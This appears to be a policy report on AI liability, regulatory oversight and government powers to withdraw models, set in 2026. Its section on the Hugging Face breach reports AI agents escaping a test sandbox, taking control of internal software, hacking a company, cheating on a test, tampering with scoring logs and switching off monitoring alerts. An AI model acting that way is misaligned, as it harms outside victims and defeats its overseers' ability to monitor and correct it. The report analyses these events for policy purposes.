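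Causation is hard to prove even for a hosted model, because the hospital has to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack. The host may at least have records of what the attacker asked and how the model replied. If the attacker ran downloaded weights on his own machine, the hospital may be unable to show which model he used. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove the labels that mark content as AI-generated, which makes misuse harder to trace.

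A developer sued over an attack that used its open model can make the marginal risk argument in court, claiming that the attacker would otherwise have used another model. This defence would be weakest for the first developer to release an open model with a new ability.

If a third party altered the model, the developer has another defence. It could argue that the weights were safe when it published them and that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm. Courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as relieving the defendant of responsibility, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. The hospital could argue convincingly that the developer should have foreseen the removal, because open models' safeguards are known to be easy to remove. The hospital would still need to show that publishing the weights was unreasonable given the benefits, and judges have had few chances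 to decide that question.

The RAISE Act expressly lets large developers argue that another person or factor was responsible. California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation in other ways or blame a person who modified the model. In Congress, two bills would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

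A revised EU product liability directive gives claimants more help. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows it is likely. Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so an injured patient could use it but the hospital could not.

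Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This helps the patient collect damages if the modifier is a company with money and a known address, but not if the modifier is an anonymous attacker. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A volunteer who uploads a model would probably be safe from these claims, while a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not be.

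## Why may oversight of the largest developers be weak?

Lawsuits usually come after the harm, and most other oversight depends on what companies disclose. The largest developers hold nearly all the evidence about their models, write the safety rules they must follow, and can easily afford the fines in US state law. The best test of oversight so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI missed several warnings, and California said its AI safety law didn't require a report. OpenAI later published a lot about the breach, but it largely decided what to publish and how much outsiders could examine.

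### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet through Artifactory, a program that supplies them with software. An internal team notices unauthorised internet access at about the same time. |
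| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to agents in the test, which are using Artifactory as a message board, and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. A day later, agents reach the internet through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its server processes and download four private code repositories. |
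| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face therefore detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role. The alarm on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

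This was nearly eight weeks after an OpenAI team had first noticed the unauthorised internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does little good if the company takes weeks to understand its own warnings.

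The victim, Hugging Face, was also unusually well placed to notice the attack. As a technology company, it could investigate the intrusion, and it found the name of an OpenAI server. A small business might have missed the attack or blamed an ordinary criminal.

### The company holds the facts

The records of what an agent did, the model and the people who ran the test are inside the company. Outsiders need the company's permission or a legal order to get access to them.

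OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, permission to investigate agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

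But OpenAI decided what the investigators would examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the first escapes in May, or the week in which OpenAI failed to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI also redacted parts of the report, though the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

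According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that, to be thorough, investigators need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Without the training data, they can describe how the agents cheated but can't easily find out whether OpenAI had accidentally rewarded cheating during training. Air crash investigators already have comparable powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board can inspect wreckage, demand records and decide what to examine, whether or not the airline agrees.

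California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell which.

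California alleges that OpenAI stonewalled its investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

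Other incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. One was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia learned of the access only after a delay. For some of that time OpenAI probably didn't know either, since it didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until late July. But even a company that knows about such an intrusion has no duty under SB 53 to tell the victim. Until somebody does, the victim can't check what the agents took or warn the people whose data it held.

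Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Their internal records may contain customers' data, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. These are reasons to keep the records from the public, but a regulator could still examine them in confidence. California's reporting system only partly allows this. The state can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may leave out whatever the company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025).

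### The company writes its own rules

Under SB 53, the developer that writes a safety framework is also the first to interpret it. This became a problem in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had added the safeguards.

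OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. A prosecutor could challenge that reply because the law bans misleading statements about compliance, but would have to show that OpenAI's reading of its own framework was unreasonable. That is hard if the framework is vague, so companies have a reason to write vaguely.

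A company can also withdraw a clear promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. SB 53 didn't prevent this, because a company only has to explain such a change, not persuade anyone that it is wise.

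The best argument for Anthropic's change, which may well be right, is that pausing while others continue could let less careful developers take the lead without making anyone safer. But a promise that applies only when the company is well ahead will rarely matter while the leading models are as close as they were that month.

Rules that companies write for themselves have some advantages. Legislators would struggle to specify tests for abilities that don't yet exist, and the Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework. A state can also extract firmer promises when a company needs something from it. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) reports that California agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company promised, among other things, to prioritise safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney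 general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety. California got those terms because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and most regulators won't have that leverage.

### Models the public never uses

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. The company never intended to release it, so SB 53 would never have required a public risk summary for it.

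OpenAI's agents went from their first known internet access to the attack in under seven weeks. The whole sequence could have fallen between two of the quarterly summaries of internal risks that California receives. Even a well-timed summary would have depended on OpenAI understanding what its agents were doing.

A developer may not fully understand what its own AI agents are doing. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A regulator that relied on the same monitoring would have had the same gaps in its information.

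Developers need to test models without their usual safeguards to learn how dangerous the models are. If the law made such tests too burdensome, companies might run fewer of them. But OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have detected the attack, so it could have run the same test and monitored it much more closely.

### Regulators with few specialists

A regulator needs people who can tell a serious finding from a harmless one and know what to ask for next. California only recently started hiring such people. In November 2025, less than two months before SB 53 took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was still planning to recruit an AI expert and technical investigators (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). In February 2026, it was building up an AI oversight programme, according to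 Reuters, as cited in Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

Other states probably have even less expertise. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI about the breach and told it to preserve its records (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, although the prototype left the company only by breaking out. This may just be loose wording in a press release, but several legal duties depend on whether a company has released a model.

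The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also think AI progress is likely to outrun government action. So in September they asked developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They stressed that the pact should not replace legislation.

Regulators have been able to act despite their lack of specialists. Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Lawyers can also hire outside experts. The admission about 80 losses of control shows that official questions can bring out facts that voluntary disclosure didn't. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame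 and colleagues (2026) expect the new Democratic majorities in Congress to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

But such investigations are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong. Preventing the next breach would require inspectors with the skill and legal right to examine a test environment before the test runs. SB 53 does not give Bonta's office a routine right to do this.

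### Governments as customers

A government that relies on a company's models may hesitate to punish it. In 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company earning $40 billion a year could manage without such a contract, which would be worth at most 0.5% of a year's revenue, but an agency that had built its work around the company's model would need time to replace it.

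Companies can cite their cooperation with government to argue for lighter rules. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, alleges that OpenAI asked California's governor to exempt companies from SB 53 if they worked with the federal government on evaluating AI (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, says the company only submitted comments on aligning the bill with other standards.

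California also depends on the companies for tax revenue. AI investment has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, and about half of the venture capital behind this is linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Yet California sued OpenAI, and the federal government forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, even though each government had reasons to protect the company it acted against. It is harder to know how often dependence on a developer has discouraged an investigation, because agencies rarely announce a decision not to investigate. Dependence should matter less while several companies offer similar models, since an agency can switch.

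### Lobbying over the rules

Companies can also weaken oversight before it starts. In 2024, OpenAI increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold, from a low base, and for the first time hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California (CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025)). That year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required independent audits. SB 53, the less strict bill that replaced it a year later, left out the audit requirement.

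Technology companies also lobbied over SB 53, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill afterwards. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the bill's whistleblower protections. Lobbying may not have caused every change, since the bill's supporters also needed the signature of a governor who had just vetoed a stricter one.

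*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, and that the law didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. An annual audit might not have caught OpenAI's problem in time, but an auditor could have asked why the company monitored its research agents less closely than its products. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

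OpenAI has also used legal pressure on its critics. In 2025, it served subpoenas on Encode, which had helped draft SB 53, and on the Midas Project, demanding their communications with lawmakers and former employees. Encode's Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's Kwon said the company was looking for links to Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court, and denied that it had opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The Midas Project still made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later, but a small group with less money might have given up.

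Large developers don't always resist stronger oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through another organisation's security. That requirement would directly address the Hugging Face case. OpenAI made the request after the attack, when tighter rules may have looked inevitable, but the requirement would still bind OpenAI if California adopted it. Industry opposition can also fail, as it did when Illinois passed an audit requirement almost unanimously.

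### What companies did without being forced

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that had no clear duty to publish it. The table separates the main voluntary steps from the required ones.

| Step | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announced its role in the breach the day after discovering it | Not under SB 53, according to the state |
| OpenAI published a 37-page technical report | No |
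| OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate | No |
| OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype on 25 July | No |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| Anthropic announced in July that Claude had broken into three organisations | Not under SB 53 |
| Anthropic described such incidents in its share prospectus | Yes, if they mattered to investors |
| OpenAI responded to California's subpoena | Yes, though the state disputes whether its answers were adequate |

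Some of these choices were expensive. A company that stops a training run has to leave costly chips idle or find other work for them, and one that shelves a model may lose customers to a rival. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its set limits. Reputation and fear of another accident can therefore influence a company even when the law doesn't.

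The choices were not entirely free, though. Hugging Face already had the server name that pointed to OpenAI when OpenAI announced its role, so staying silent would have been risky. The German case, which the public learned about only when Reuters reported it, is a better indication of what happens without such pressure. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's information page on AI reporting, says that voluntary reporting is not consistent and sufficient across all developers.

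The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord at the White House committing the companies to "robust internal controls" (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. But nobody can enforce the accord in court. If a company hires an undemanding auditor or stops using one, the government can complain but can't fine the company under the accord.

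The accord could still do some good. Journalists, employees and investors can compare a company's behaviour with its public promises, and companies may accept a burden more easily if their competitors accept it too. But the accord also gives each company an excuse to stop complying if another does.

### Enforcement and fines

As of December 2026, California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 or announced the outcome of the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Its case against OpenAI relies on older laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that the company broke a law against unfair competition and created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. A court must now decide whether these laws apply to agents that escape from a test.

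If California did use SB 53, the fines would be small. The law firm O’Melveny confirms a maximum of $1 million per violation. In August 2026, The Business Times reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion for OpenAI, an unaudited figure. At $40 billion a year, the company takes in about $76,000 a minute:

time to earn back a fine = fine ÷ $76,000 per minute

| Law | Maximum fine | Time at $40 billion a year |
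|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, or $1.2 billion |

Suppose a company could avoid a violation by delaying a new model for a week, and the model would raise its revenue by 1%. The delay would cost it about $7.7 million in sales, nearly eight times California's maximum fine of $1 million. If it thought the chance of being fined was one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000, and a company that cared only about money would release the model on schedule.

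The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change that calculation. The EU bases the maximum on revenue in the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company it would be lower than current revenue implies. But the Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and nobody knows how willing it will be to do so.

The sums in California's lawsuit are harder to predict. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after counting many thousands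 of small violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to work out how much a company earned from careless testing.

Breaking the law can hurt a company in ways beyond a fine. Business customers may leave a supplier that a court has found to be careless with security, and a company preparing to sell shares has to explain the case to investors. A court order to change its practices could hurt it even more, and California is seeking one against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A company can pay a fine and carry on as before, but if it defies an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt and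 keep raising the penalty until it obeys.

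## What can governments do to stop or withdraw a model?

A government can take a closed model offline within hours, because one company controls access to it. It can stop an open-weight release only if the developer has to obey its orders and hasn't yet published the weights. After publication, it can restrict the companies that host, buy or build on the model, but people with private copies can keep using it. The US government ordered a closed model offline in June 2026, though it is doubtful that export law allowed it to.

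### The June 2026 order

At the start of June, federal policy let developers decide whether to release their models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the order states that this framework doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals for new models.

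A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that the model launched on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second new model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

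Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without consulting anyone. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to limit semiconductor exports to China, usually naming particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

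David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government acted because a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

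Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards, which revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. If that is right, blocking Claude alone protected almost nobody, since an attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

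The government and Anthropic were already in dispute before the June order. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. These events make it easier to suspect that the government singled Anthropic out, but they don't show that the security concern was false. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later.

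The government eased the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned to the public on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions in late July. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Other developers therefore had no official explanation of why Fable was too dangerous in June but acceptable in July.

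Foreign governments and customers noticed how suddenly access could end. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a US power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) saw an opportunity for open models, particularly cheaper Chinese ones.

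### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules cover technology as well as physical goods. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer Fable's weights would probably count. It is less clear that serving a customer in Paris would, because he receives only the model's answers to his questions.

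Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat those answers as a release of the model. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In the letter, the department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

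Commerce's best argument is probably that selling Claude's answers gradually transfers the technology if a rival can train a model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers write.

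The distillation argument would also justify a much narrower order. The risk comes from large-scale collection, such as the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had collected. A customer who asks Claude to check a spreadsheet learns almost nothing about how to build a rival model. Commerce could have addressed the risk by requiring Anthropic to verify heavy users or limit their requests.

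Another possible basis, Rozenshtein suggests, is that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, for example, software for cyberattacks. That could justify an order to block such answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

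In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. This suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover hosted access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass the bill. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but Fable's return a week later may have given judges less reason to decide the question.

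### If the model had been open

If Commerce had sent the same letter to Amazon in November, shortly before Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the order might well have worked. Amazon would still have had the only copies. Putting weights on a public website also makes them available abroad, which looks much more like an export than answering a question does, and Amazon couldn't realistically have published them for Americans only.

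A letter sent after publication would have achieved little, because other people would already have had copies. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations also generally excludes published technology and software from export controls. Something counts as published if its owner makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Requiring a licence to export something that foreigners can already download would serve little purpose, and the exclusion also protects the free exchange of information.

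According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exclusion for Fable. The exclusion fits an open-weight model better, because Anthropic never distributed Fable's weights. But a licence with commercial conditions, like Kimi K3's, could still lead to a dispute over whether the developer had published the model without restrictions.

A Chinese model poses a more basic obstacle, because Moonshot isn't exporting anything from the United States when it uploads weights from China and so doesn't need an American licence. Commerce could write to American companies that host the model, but not to everyone else who has downloaded it.

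The United States has already tried to control model weights through a public rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and certain closed model weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and did not cover open-weight models. A company could therefore have needed a licence to move a closed model's weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish the weights of an equally capable model online. This looks odd as security policy, but requiring a licence for published weights would have clashed with the exclusion for published information and probably brought a free-speech lawsuit.

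The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Commerce therefore had no standing control on weights to apply to Fable a year later. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on AI and chips, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technology controls from the deemed export rule because of the effect on business inside the United States. The June order made no such exemption, and it cut Anthropic's foreign researchers off from models they might have helped to fix.

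### Reviewing models before release

A review before release works for both open and closed models, because the developer still controls every authorised copy. It is more important for an open model, because officials can't withdraw the model after release if they missed a problem.

In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The article relied on three unnamed people familiar with the policy, and the White House hadn't yet published the framework. The White House doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed or dropped the exemption since. With or without the exemption, a developer could publish a model's weights without a review, because the reviews were voluntary.

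There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Open models are usually some months behind closed ones, so officials who have tested the best closed models have a rough idea of what open models will soon be able to do. A small developer may also be unable to afford a long delay. But tests of a closed model reveal less about what an attacker could do by retraining an open one, and an open model can be ahead of closed models in some specialised ability.

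A response in Tech Policy Press to the industry's campaign against restrictions rejects both banning open models and exempting them from safety rules. It argues that the ordinary use of open models poses foreseeable risks, and that developers should have to reduce these to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. This is persuasive as applied to American developers, who would have to comply, but Chinese developers could ignore an American review. The US government can still test their models after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only warn people.

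### Controls on chips

Chip controls can slow a foreign developer before it has a model to publish. They apply to companies that sell or rent out advanced chips, which have more to lose by breaking US law than an anonymous person who has downloaded a model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and describes Chinese developers as still constrained by a shortage of computing power.

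The number of chips needed for one such run is not enormous. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, then:

chips needed = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6,400

That is less than half a percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A developer needs many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage still hurts. But smuggling or renting a few thousand chips could be enough for the final training run of a model that then spreads worldwide. Running K3 takes only about 24 chips, so chip controls do very little to stop people using a model that already exists.

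Renting chips in overseas data centres has been an important gap in US controls. A Just Security article arguing for restrictions on Chinese models says their developers have used these data centres, as well as smuggled chips, to get round the controls. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to the Washington think tank CNAS. Enforcing it will depend on data centres in other countries knowing who their customers really are. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought in November that Congress might also restrict chip exports before its session ended.

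### Sanctions, hosts and government purchases

Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table". If the Treasury put a developer on its main sanctions list, Americans would generally have to stop doing business with it. This could cut off payments, investment and paid access to the developer's servers. Sanctions wouldn't delete any weights, and the exemption for informational materials that Stout describes might protect people who only download them.

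Sanctions could nevertheless make some open models hard to host, depending on the licence. A large American host needs a separate commercial agreement with Moonshot to offer K3, and sanctions could forbid it to sign or keep one. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, so a host can offer it without an agreement with Z.ai. The same sanctions would restrict the hosting of K3 more than that of GLM-5.2, even if GLM-5.2 were more dangerous. Developers that expected sanctions would also have a reason to choose a more permissive licence.

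The government could instead regulate hosts directly, for example by making them liable for harm done with Chinese models. Stout thinks the companies that provide access are often best placed to act, and that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. One advantage of regulating hosts is that Congress could cover American open models too. But liability based only on a model's nationality could push a host from a well-tested Chinese model to a more dangerous American one. It would also leave foreign hosts unregulated.

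A procurement ban is easier to enforce, because the government controls its own computers and contracts. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, a bill in the House, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A supplier with both public and private customers might drop the Chinese model altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

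The ban would cover little else. Criminals and companies with no federal customers could go on using Qwen. Agencies might also struggle to check what their suppliers use, since many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of Qwen and their makers may not say so.

The case for such a ban is more about the user's security than about proliferation. An agency that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't send its data to China, and its staff can inspect the weights. The argument in Just Security is that these protections are real but insufficient, because models are too complex for an inspection to rule out hidden faults. That is a good reason to be careful with a model that handles sensitive government work, but a weaker reason to keep a school from using the model to translate letters.

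### Withdrawal from the EU market

The European Commission has an express power that the Commerce Department lacked in June. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine under the Act. The power covers foreign developers that supply the EU market.

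The developer of a closed model could comply with a European order by blocking customers in the EU. Some would use a foreign address or a VPN to get round the block, but most businesses would not. Customers elsewhere could keep using the model, so the order needn't cause a worldwide shutdown like the one in June.

Withdrawing an open-weight model would mostly mean that the developer stopped offering the file and European companies became reluctant to use it. Europeans could still download it from a mirror abroad. A Chinese developer with no money or staff in Europe might also ignore the fine, although it would risk losing European customers for its hosted service. The Commission's power is therefore strongest against developers that want to sell in Europe.

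### Three bills in Congress

By mid-November 2026, three House bills had proposed different approaches. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government the power to stop dangerous activity. The American AI Security Act would require reviews before release. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would limit only what the government itself uses.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | CHINA FIREWALL Act |
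|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican | Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a Republican |
| Main duties | Developers assess safety, report incidents and undergo independent audits | Developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and after substantial modifications | Agencies keep Chinese open-weight models off their devices and avoid software that relies on them |
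| Power to stop a model | Commerce can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Developers generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release | None outside government |
| Time limit | An emergency order needs no advance review | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension | Not applicable |
| Progress by mid-November | Introduced in June | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees | Introduced on 1 October and sent to one House committee |

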